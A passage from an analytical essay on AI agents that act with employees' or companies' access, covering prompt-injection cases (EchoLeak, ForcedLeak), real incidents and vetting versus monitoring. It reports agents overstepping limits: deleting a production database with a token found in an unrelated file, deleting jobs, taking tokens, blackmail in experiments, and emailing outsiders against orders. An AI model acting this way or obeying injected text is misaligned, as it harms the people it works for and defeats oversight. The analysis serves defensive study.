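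Calling an agent disloyal also doesn't show that it has humanlike motives. The evidence for its reasons comes mostly from the reasoning it writes, which may not reflect what produced the action. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmailing models were partly continuing a familiar kind of story. The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the model, but less to the employer, whose mail server would accept the blackmail message either way.

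It can also be unclear whom the agent should be loyal to. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In some runs, it helped him conceal the payment. In another, it sent details from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. That agent was disloyal to the founder, but it arguably served the company and its investors. An agent working through an employee's account could face the same conflict, since the employee gives the instructions but the employer grants the access. Lynch and colleagues argue that the agent should refuse to help and go no further, because it may have misread the evidence and can't take back a sent message.

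## Cases from workplaces

Agents have also misused access in real companies, though less is publicly documented about these cases than about the experiments. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 are described in enough detail to examine whose access the agent used and whose words caused it to act. Only one, the takeover of Instagram accounts, is known to have involved real attackers, and that agent had its company's authority rather than an employee's. In three others, researchers or a company's own security team were testing the agent. In the remaining three, an agent deleted something people needed without any attacker being involved.

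### Text from an outsider

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks it something, it searches the services connected to the employee's account, such as mail and files, and adds what it finds to the model's input. A stranger can get text into that input by emailing the employee.

Researchers at Aim Labs worked out how such an email could also extract data, in an attack they named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attack could automatically extract any data in the material Copilot was working with, and it didn't rely on the employee doing anything in particular. Reddy and Gujral add in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that one email was enough and that the sender didn't have to log in to anything.

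EchoLeak meets Gallo's four conditions for a confused deputy if the email's author is treated as the requester. The author couldn't read the employee's files, but Copilot could, and the email caused it to use that access. Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack, but Reddy and Gujral list several defences that EchoLeak got past, including a classifier for injected instructions and a control on links. Nasr and colleagues later found the same weakness in detectors more generally.

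EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers at Aim Labs, who told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix about four months later, in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft is better placed than anyone else to know, but the flaw was open for months after the report, and a theft of this kind would have looked in many ways like Copilot fetching files for its user.

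The second case concerns Agentforce, a platform from the software company Salesforce that lets businesses run agents on their customer records. Noma Security reported the flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) explains that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce together with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns enquiries from a public web form into sales records. The attack would have gone like this:

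1. An outsider fills in the form and hides instructions in the description field.
2. Salesforce stores the enquiry as a lead, meaning a possible customer.
3. An employee later asks Agentforce about the company's leads.
4. The agent reads the description and follows both the employee's request and the planted text.
5. It sends customer data to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, so an outsider could have taken it over.

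The fourth step resembles the bug ticket containing an instruction for the engineer's agent to deploy. The employee asked an ordinary question and was entitled to the answer. The person who wanted the data had access only to a public form.

The fifth step is more like Hardy's compiler, whose debugging code became unsafe without anyone changing it. An entry on Salesforce's list likewise became unsafe when a registration lapsed.

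Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses. Enforcing the list limits where an agent can send data, whatever text it has read. A stranger's text can still influence the agent in other ways, such as by changing what it tells the employee about a lead.

The evidence supports treating ForcedLeak as an attack that could have happened, since the method came from Noma's researchers. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine describe it that way. Information Security Buzz instead reports that "bad actors" planted instructions and that customer data left the company. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* also suggests a real theft, but its first paragraph describes only what attackers could have done. The severity scores of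 9.3 out of 10 for EchoLeak and 9.4 for ForcedLeak rate how bad the flaws are, and a flaw can score that high without anyone having used it.

### Someone talking to the agent

In the next two cases, the requester typed to the agent directly. In 2025, the security team at the software company ServiceNow got the company's agent for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) summarises an interview in which Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, described the incident.

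Cross doesn't mention whose credentials the agent held. But someone who asks how much holiday they have left can't normally edit the company's salary table, so the agent probably had access that its ordinary users lacked. That would make it a shared agent like Quarkslab's medical assistant, and a confused deputy under any of the definitions.

According to Cross, the agent could call a function that wrote to the salary database. It wasn't supposed to use the function, but nothing prevented it. (Cross's opening summary says the agent had only "read access" to salaries, which doesn't fit the rest of the article, where the agent changes the records.) Cross concludes that the fault lay in the permissions, not the model.

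The conclusion is reasonable for this agent. It doesn't need to write to the salary database to answer questions about leave, so ServiceNow could remove that permission without affecting its work. The advice is harder to apply to an agent that enters approved pay rises, because that agent does need to write to the database. The software would then have to establish who asked for each change and whether they were entitled to it. For such high-risk actions, Casey recommends that the agent prepare the change and a person approve it.

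In Meta's case, by contrast, the agent acted for the company and used no employee's login. In March 2026, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could help them recover their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of a password reset. An attacker could ask it to add the attacker's own address to someone else's account.

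Over the last weekend of May, attackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password* (2026), from the consumer website All About Cookies, reports a total of 20,225 affected accounts between 17 April and 31 May, or about 450 a day.

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and switched the tool off. That day, the method was spreading through several channels on the messaging service Telegram. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report by 404 Media that users had discussed the flaw there since March. Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said that the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. Engadget notes that Meta didn't explain why the tool had such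 a flaw.

This is close to Hardy's original problem. Meta's assistant had authority over every account, and the attacker, who had none over the target's account, chose which account the assistant would change. Meta couldn't use Quarkslab's check on the logged-in user, because people who ask for a password reset usually can't log in. Account recovery traditionally relies instead on sending the reset link to an address already on file, and an assistant that adds a new address on request removes that protection.

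According to Engadget, attackers could also request password resets for accounts with two-factor authentication, but they couldn't take these accounts over. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. This check took place outside the conversation, so nothing the attacker typed to the assistant could satisfy it.

### The PocketOS deletion

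PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

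The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token to do so, searched for one, and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The backups that Railway kept with the volume seemed to be gone as well, and the newest copy PocketOS could find to restore was three months old.

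The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway agree on most of these facts but describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could do anything else. According to Crane, Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every one of them is "effectively root", a term for unlimited access. Railway replied in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), which describes four kinds of access:

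| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | What the user has agreed to let an outside application do |

Both descriptions fit the same token. Crane made it for domains, and it had the widest scope Railway offers. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice of scope clear, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work needed.

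If Abdelwahab's list is right, Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to an environment. But the first three kinds of token on the list differ in where they work, while the token's intended use, managing domains, differed from deleting a volume in the kind of action involved. A project token for the production environment, where the domains were, would still have worked where the agent did the damage, and nothing in Abdelwahab's list suggests that it would have allowed changes to domains but refused to delete a volume. A token for the staging environment alone should have prevented the loss, but it would have been useless for managing the domains of a live service.

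This is overreach, because nobody asked for the deletion. It is also a literal case of ambient authority. Crane never gave the agent this token for the task, but the token was on a computer where the agent could read files, and that was enough for the system to permit the deletion.

Railway's protections also depended on how a deletion was requested. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent as a command, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway had designed its safeguards mainly for people using the website. Abdelwahab writes that the 48-hour delay now applies to both methods. According to the same post, Railway has recovered the database with all of PocketOS's data, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

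When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This text is good evidence of what the agent's instructions contained but weaker evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question that assumed it had done wrong. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording. An engineer would probably have read the rule more broadly.

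### Amazon's Kiro and the December outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a 13-hour outage in a tool that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved hadn't required it. One senior employee called the outages small "but entirely foreseeable".

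In a published reply, Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It describes the event as extremely limited. One service failed in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand.

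The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's reply concerns the permission to delete the environment, while the Financial Times' sources described the decision to delete it, and the outage required both. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but Amazon's reply doesn't address whether an engineer would have thought this a sensible way to fix the problem.

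Amazon's remedy suggests that the choice mattered as well. Besides the access settings, the company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Review lets a second person stop a bad plan, whether it came from an engineer or an agent, but it doesn't change what a role permits.

It is less clear what happened in a second incident, which three employees said involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. Amazon referred to "both instances" in its comments to the Financial Times and said that the second hadn't affected a service that customers use. In a later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident disrupted only an internal system, but someone who read only the post would conclude that there was no second incident.

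### Inside an AI developer

AI developers use their own agents heavily, often on systems more important than a cost report. Anthropic says in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that it used this model internally more than any other at the time. The same model searched for a token at PocketOS.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026, includes a case from the company's own computing cluster, a large group of machines that run many people's jobs. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists the title of the relevant section, 5.2.5, as "An instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, gives the details.

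An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the additional agents, so it found out only because the jobs were gone.

Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible and resembles the PocketOS agent's written explanation that it had expected to affect only the staging environment. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't confirm its reading, because monitoring was missing and there is no record to check.

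If Anthropic is right, the case is still overreach, whatever the agent was trying to do. The agents in Kanchi's experiment also cancelled jobs that weren't theirs, but to gain an advantage over a rival. The cluster's permissions would have allowed the deletions in either case. The difference matters to the people who train the model, because a careless agent may need better information about which jobs belong to it, while more information won't fix an agent that cancels other people's jobs on purpose.

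The chain of agents makes it harder to identify the requester. The employee asked for something broad, the main agent divided up the work, and the old instructions determined how much freedom the other agents got. Whoever wrote those instructions may have had a good reason at the time, and the employee may not have known they still applied.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic, describes wider monitoring of internal agents and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls would suit this case, since nobody seems to have intended to remove the protection.

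### What the public record leaves out

These cases do not show how often agents misuse their access. Measuring that would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many went wrong, and case reports cover only some of the failures. Crane lists several other failures by Cursor, including one in which the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and calls them a pattern. They may be one, but a tool with very many users would accumulate a list like this even if it rarely failed.

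Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. A company that logs its engineers' changes could compare the rate of mistakes with and without the tools.

The cases are also a skewed sample of what goes wrong, because each had to come to light somehow:

| Case | How it came to light | Who gave the main account |
|---|---|---|
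| EchoLeak | Researchers looked for a flaw | The security firm that found it |
| ForcedLeak | Researchers looked for a flaw | A firm that sells security for AI agents |
| ServiceNow salaries | The company tested its own agent | A firm that sells controls for AI agents |
| Instagram takeovers | The method spread on Telegram | Reporters and Meta |
| PocketOS | The database was gone | The customer and the hosting company |
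| Kiro | A service stopped working | Unnamed employees and Amazon |
| Anthropic's cluster | Jobs were missing | The developer of the agent |

In all three cases without an attacker, the agent deleted something, and people notice when a database disappears. They are much less likely to notice an agent that read the wrong folder or changed one figure in a spreadsheet. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to spot. Deletions may therefore be a small part of what agents do outside their assignments, even though they make up nearly all of the well-known cases.

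Monitoring finds some of the quieter failures, depending on how much traffic it covers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors check certain kinds of internal agent traffic in full but sample one broad category at 0.2%. If the monitor samples exchanges independently, then by the formula for repeated attacks, an incident of 100 exchanges in that category has about an 18% chance of having at least one sampled.

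Even a sampled exchange might look harmless on its own, and few employers watch their agents as closely as an AI developer does. Problems can go unnoticed for a long time even at a developer. According to the blogger thezvi, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic learned of this only from a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

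A company that finds a failure may also choose not to disclose it. The blogger credits Anthropic with revealing things it didn't have to, assuming it isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Amazon never released its internal report on the December outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public knows about Kiro's part because employees talked to a newspaper. Some Amazon employees were already sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools for coding.

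Nearly everyone who has described these cases had something to gain from a particular explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, so a fault in the access settings harms it less than a fault in the agent. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling what agents may do, reached a similar conclusion about its own test. Fortune (2026) described the PocketOS deletion, under the name "Rabbit OS", in a report on ServiceNow's presentation to financial analysts. A ServiceNow executive argued there that standalone AI products can't solve such problems because none of them can govern a whole system.

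Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had already contacted lawyers when he published his account. He believed he had lost three months of customers' data, and his distress shows in the post. He quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive to his first complaint, but later writes that the chief executive hasn't responded publicly. Railway had customers to reassure, and in its post it puts much of the blame on the agent, the old command route and the choice of token.

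A motive doesn't make an explanation false, and most of these explanations are probably true as far as they go, but later summaries add little independent support. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, has an entry on PocketOS that relies on press reports, which are based largely on what Crane and Railway wrote. To judge the competing explanations, an outsider would need the employee's request, the text the agent had read and the commands it ran, in order. Amazon presumably has most of this for the December outage, but even Anthropic doesn't have it for the cluster case.

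## Does trust in the employee limit the risk?

The Amazon engineer, the founder of PocketOS and the Anthropic employee with the cluster all had access that no company would hand to a stranger, and nobody has suggested that any of them meant harm. Their agents did damage anyway. This matters for an argument that an employer might use to decide that agents need few controls of their own:

1. Only vetted staff have access to the sensitive systems.
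2. Vetted staff rarely choose to do harm.
3. Whatever happens through their access is something they chose to do.
4. They answer for what happens through their access, which keeps them careful.

If all four premises hold, letting agents use employees' access adds little risk, because the company already accepted roughly the same risk when it hired those employees.

This argument is reconstructed from developers' reasoning about narrower questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes vetting among the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic checks certain users by hand before exempting them from the filters that block help with such weapons. For sabotage by a model, the report's summary lists monitoring, security controls and audits of the model for dangerous goals, but not vetting. Anthropic therefore relies on a person's trustworthiness to limit the danger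 from that person's requests, but uses other safeguards against the model's own actions. Even the exemptions carry some risk. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "exploiting exemptions for trusted users" among the ways to get persistent harmful help from a model.

### Who the vetted people are

It can be hard to find out whether a company's staff have been vetted, because large companies often leave the checking to someone else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, about 50,000 people used its models through human feedback platforms where the filters on biological weapons were off by mistake. Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic admitted that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the individuals and small groups with limited resources in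 its less demanding weapons scenario. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

A few contractors at such vendors also exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the key could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

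This case shows that "vetted" can describe checks of very uneven quality, and that a company may not know how good the checks were until something goes wrong. But these contractors were rating and testing models, so the case isn't evidence of what happens when an agent uses an employee's login.

### What vetting can establish

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes what vetting usually covers. Before hiring, an employer checks the applicant's identity documents, looks for a criminal record and confirms their education and work history. It may also look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. After hiring, it may monitor how employees use its computers and give them a confidential way to report concerns about colleagues.

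Little evidence shows that any of this predicts conduct. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in the field have a limited empirical basis, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is about to do harm. Some personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk. Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, so checking for hostile plans at hiring could not have caught them. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because the most skilled insiders avoid discovery.

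*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) lists several people who misused access to highly classified material, including Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state. These cases show that trusted people can do great harm, but not how often they do, because the list leaves out everyone who had similar access and did nothing wrong.

The second premise is probably still true, and Anthropic's filter failure somewhat supports it. Afterwards, Anthropic had a model search everything the users had typed for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

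So roughly 50,000 people, many of them poorly screened, had access to unfiltered models, and the search found no clear attempt to get help with a weapon. This suggests that few people try this, with or without good vetting. But the search covered only one rare crime. What the contractors did when they took the API key was much less extreme, and a company should expect that kind of misconduct more often.

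A bigger weakness of the second premise is the word "choose", because official definitions of insider risk also cover unintentional harm. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". Guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also covers carelessness and mistakes. By these definitions, a loyal accountant is an insider risk if either they or their agent falls for a phishing email.

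Vetting is poorly suited to finding people like that accountant. Martin and Mercer adopt a common model in which a trustworthy person has benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Criminal records and debts bear mainly on intentions and integrity, and a clean record is no evidence of competence or consistency. Someone supervising an agent needs those two qualities at least as much, because they have to understand the commands it proposes and read them as carefully in the afternoon as in the morning.

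### Whose choice an agent's action is

Before agents, the third premise was roughly true. Attackers could misuse an employee's login through phishing or forged web requests, but most actions taken under that login came from something the employee had typed or clicked. With an agent, a stranger's email can trigger an action, as in EchoLeak, or the agent can overreach without anyone prompting it to, as agents did in about a fifth of the runs by Zhang and colleagues.

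An agent may also use access that the employee never meant to give it. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during an internal pilot. In rare instances, the model also sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Even an employee who carefully chose which tokens to give such an agent would not have chosen everything it did.

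The third premise has to justify applying the low rate of bad choices among staff to the actions that agents take with their access. A defender of the argument could reply that the employee chose to use the agent and knew it might make mistakes. That may be a good reason to hold the employee responsible, but it doesn't show that the agent will make bad choices as rarely as the employee does. Similarly, when a homeowner chooses a builder and hands over the keys, the homeowner's honesty is no evidence about whether the builder steals.

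If Anthropic has exempted a vetted biologist from its filters, the biologist's agent may work without them too. Someone who could never pass the vetting might then take over the agent through prompt injection. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considered this possibility in its August report and rated it extremely unlikely to give meaningful help with a biological weapon. One of its reasons is that a dependable way to hijack exempted agents would also provide free use of an expensive model for ordinary work. People would therefore already have a strong incentive to build one, yet no significant operation of this kind is known.

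This is decent evidence that hijacking agents on a large scale is hard, but weaker evidence that it is hard for a single attacker with one target. When the risk is help with weapons, Anthropic can also argue that meaningful help would take repeated exchanges over weeks, which a hijacked agent would be less likely to provide unnoticed. That argument doesn't apply to a customer database, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

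### Whose name is in the log

The fourth premise depends on being able to trace an action to the person responsible. Under impersonation, the receiving system can't tell the agent from the employee, so the log shows the employee's name no matter who caused the action. An employer that relies on this log may accuse an employee who didn't know what their agent was doing.

An employee who deletes a database on purpose can also blame the agent, and nothing in the server's log would disprove it. The harness may have kept its own record of the agent's commands, but if that record is on the employee's computer, the employee may be able to change or remove it. Martin and Mercer describe deterrence as making would-be insiders feel vulnerable to detection, and a plausible excuse makes them feel less vulnerable. Impersonation therefore weakens the fourth premise even for deliberate harm by a person,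 which is the case the premise fits best.

Only 28% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata survey could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person. Those organisations would still need to find out whether that person had asked for the action.

Agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, has long dealt with representatives who go beyond their instructions. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, a company must generally honour a deal if it gave its representative authority to make it (actual authority), or if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that it had (apparent authority). If the representative had neither, the company can usually refuse the deal or approve it afterwards. If it refuses, the other side may be able to sue the representative.

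Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to find prices for laptops, and the agent uses the manager's email account to order 400. The supplier sees an order from someone the company put in charge of purchasing, so the company may well have to pay. The traditional legal view treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, so the software can't be sued and has no money or job to lose. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable, and that nobody had agreed on who else should be.

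In this example the company bears the cost, while the fourth premise is about the manager's fear of consequences. An employer could discipline managers for whatever their agents do. That might make managers check more, and the discipline would be fair if they had a realistic chance of noticing the order before it went out. But the threat can affect the agent's behaviour only by making the manager more attentive.

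### A calculation with assumed figures

The effect of better vetting depends on how much of the harm comes from deliberate acts by staff. The figures below are invented, because nobody has published good ones for an ordinary company:

```
S = staff with access                                  1,000
d = yearly chance that one of them does
    deliberate harm                                    0.05%
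N = agent sessions a year                              5,000,000
a = chance that a session does comparable harm
    that no employee chose                             one in a million

expected events a year = S × d  +  N × a
                       = 0.5    +  5
                       = 5.5
```

Five million sessions is 5,000 a year for each employee, or about 20 per working day. That is a lot for someone who types every request, but less so for someone whose agents run on a schedule or start other agents.

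Now suppose the company makes its vetting ten times better, so that the yearly chance of deliberate harm falls to 0.005%. Expected events drop from 5.5 to 5.05, or by about 8%. The table compares this with some other changes:

| Assumption | Deliberate harm by staff | Harm by agents that no employee chose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Vetting ten times better | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 |
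| Agents ten times safer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Staff stop 80% of harmful agent actions in time | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agents a hundred times safer | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

In the last row, staff are again the main source of harm, and vetting that was ten times better would cut the total from 0.55 to 0.1. The two sources are equal when a session has a one in ten million chance of doing harm. This break-even point depends only on the number of sessions per employee and the chance of deliberate harm, not on the size of the company.

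The calculation also treats every event as equally damaging. Someone who plans an attack can pick the most valuable target and hide the evidence, so the average deliberate act may do far more damage than the average accident. If it does 20 times as much, deliberate acts contribute 10 units of damage and agents' accidents contribute 5, and the better vetting cuts the total from 15 to 6. An organisation that mainly fears spies therefore has good reason to spend heavily on vetting. But vetting cannot bring the total below 5, because it doesn't reduce the damage from agents' accidents.

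Agents that share a model tend to fail together, so even if the company averages five incidents a year, it might have several years with few or none and then dozens in a week.

A clean record would be only weak evidence that the company's own figures are better than these. If 1,000 employees do no known harm for a year, the result is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with each having a yearly chance of causing harm of about 0.3%, six times the figure assumed above. To show that agents cause harm in fewer than one in a million sessions, the company would need about three million independent sessions without harm. It would also have to be sure it would have noticed any harm, and the workplace cases give little reason for such confidence.

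### What the argument gets right

Trust in the employee does limit the risk that users will tell agents to do harm. If a company restricts a powerful model to a few hundred people it knows, the model will receive fewer malicious requests than if anyone could use it. It will also run fewer sessions, which reduces the risk from the agents themselves.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI developers, treats thorough vetting, a low number of flagged employees and strong deterrence as evidence that staff lack a motive for harm. It also warns that even excellent personnel security can't eliminate the danger, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections against model theft stop sophisticated insiders.

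Good staff can also supervise their agents. The engineer who asked for a summary of a bug ticket would probably notice that the task didn't call for a deployment. An employee may know things that the agent doesn't, for instance that a supplier never changes its bank details by email. In the table above, attentive staff reduce the risk much more than better vetting does.

But an employee can check only some of what an agent does. With 20 sessions a day and 30 actions per session, they would have 600 actions to check, more than one per minute of an eight-hour day. In practice, they would check a few and trust the agent with the rest. In the Anthropic cluster case, one agent started others that ran without permission checks, so the employee had no request to refuse.

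Trust in an employee can increase the risk from their agent, because the most trusted employees are likely to have the most access, which lets their agents do the most damage. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which people keep their old access rights each time they change jobs within an organisation. Someone who has worked in four departments over fifteen years may still be able to open the files of all four. Most such people never look at the old files, but an agent that uses their account to search for anything relevant may open them on its first day.

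### The agent as an insider

If vetting the employee doesn't cover the agent, the employer could try to vet the agent. Pistillo and colleagues propose something similar in a June 2026 memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. They reduce insider risk to authorised access and actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. A model deployed inside a government agency can meet both conditions. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, had already reached more than 1.3 million users.

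The memo points out that most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or to personnel, so insider-risk programmes may not cover models. The gap is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because if an employee's agent leaks a document, the existing definitions could count the employee as an unwitting insider. The programme would then cover the leak, but it would look for warning signs in the employee, who may have none.

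Pistillo and colleagues also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That goes too far, as a comparison of the safeguards makes clear. The first two columns below draw on both papers:

| Check on staff | Nearest equivalent for a model | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Work history | The developer's published description and test results | The seller usually writes them |
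| Criminal record | A register of misconduct by AI systems, perhaps kept by a public institute | A new version has no record of its own |
| Links to hostile groups | The model's origin and training data | The employer usually can't inspect the data |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of how the model acts under pressure or temptation | The model may recognise a test |
| Monitoring at work | Logs of the agent's actions, reviewed by people or other models | There may be far too many actions to review |
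| Discipline or dismissal | Withdrawing the model's access | The prospect may not deter it |

A model can be easier to vet than a person because an employer can test it a thousand times overnight under slightly different conditions, which isn't possible with a job applicant. Delaney and colleagues recommend honeypot tests, in which a model seems to have an unmonitored opportunity to act against its developer. Such tests can find common faults and help compare models, but they can't realistically prove a one-in-a-million failure rate.

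Monitoring also applies to AI models. For people, it already matters more than the initial check, because most known malicious insiders turned after joining. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to keep verifying a model's reliability for as long as they use it, and to decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke its access. Martin and Mercer add that a model needs the same scrutiny again after each upgrade. An upgraded model is somewhat like a new employee who keeps the previous one's access.

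Anthropic has gone further with this than most employers could. According to thezvi, it plans to use AI to search its development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Its present system shows how hard that is. One stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold so that researchers can concentrate on the worst cases, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. The researchers then read about 50 sequences of agent actions a week.

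Missing a fault when vetting a model also has wider effects than missing one when vetting an accountant, because every employee who uses the model gets an agent with that fault.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supports the idea that models need separate attention. Delaney and colleagues report that developers who sign the Code promise to guard against insiders, including models that sabotage the developers' work or copy themselves out of their control. Delaney and colleagues instead distinguish misbehaving models from malicious staff and ask developers for an argument about each. Under either approach, a developer can't answer concerns about its models by describing how well it vets its staff.

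An agent misled by a stranger doesn't fit well into either of Delaney and colleagues' categories, because the employee is loyal and the agent may have no aim of its own. The guide covers intentional or goal-directed risks but not failures of ability, and it considers outsiders only when they work with an insider. The access controls and monitoring it recommends would also help against a misled agent, but a developer could complete both arguments without discussing this kind of agent.

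Risk reports can also exclude mistakes. Anthropic's sabotage scenario in February included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but thezvi reports that the corresponding scenario in August excludes honest mistakes. That limit may be sensible for a report about catastrophes, but it means a "low" rating doesn't cover the risk that an agent will delete an employer's database by mistake.

Insider programmes also depend on the employer being able to monitor an insider and withdraw their access. An agent that works through an employee's login has no separate access to withdraw, so the employer would have to suspend the employee's account, which would also lock out the employee and any other agents using it.

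## Ways to tie an agent's authority to the person who asked

Giving the agent its own credential solves that problem, but the credential doesn't show whether the employee wanted a particular action. To determine that, the software that allows or refuses the action needs a fact that distinguishes a deployment the engineer requested from one that a bug ticket prompted. The proposed remedies differ mainly in which fact they use, and some use none.

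### What agent frameworks check

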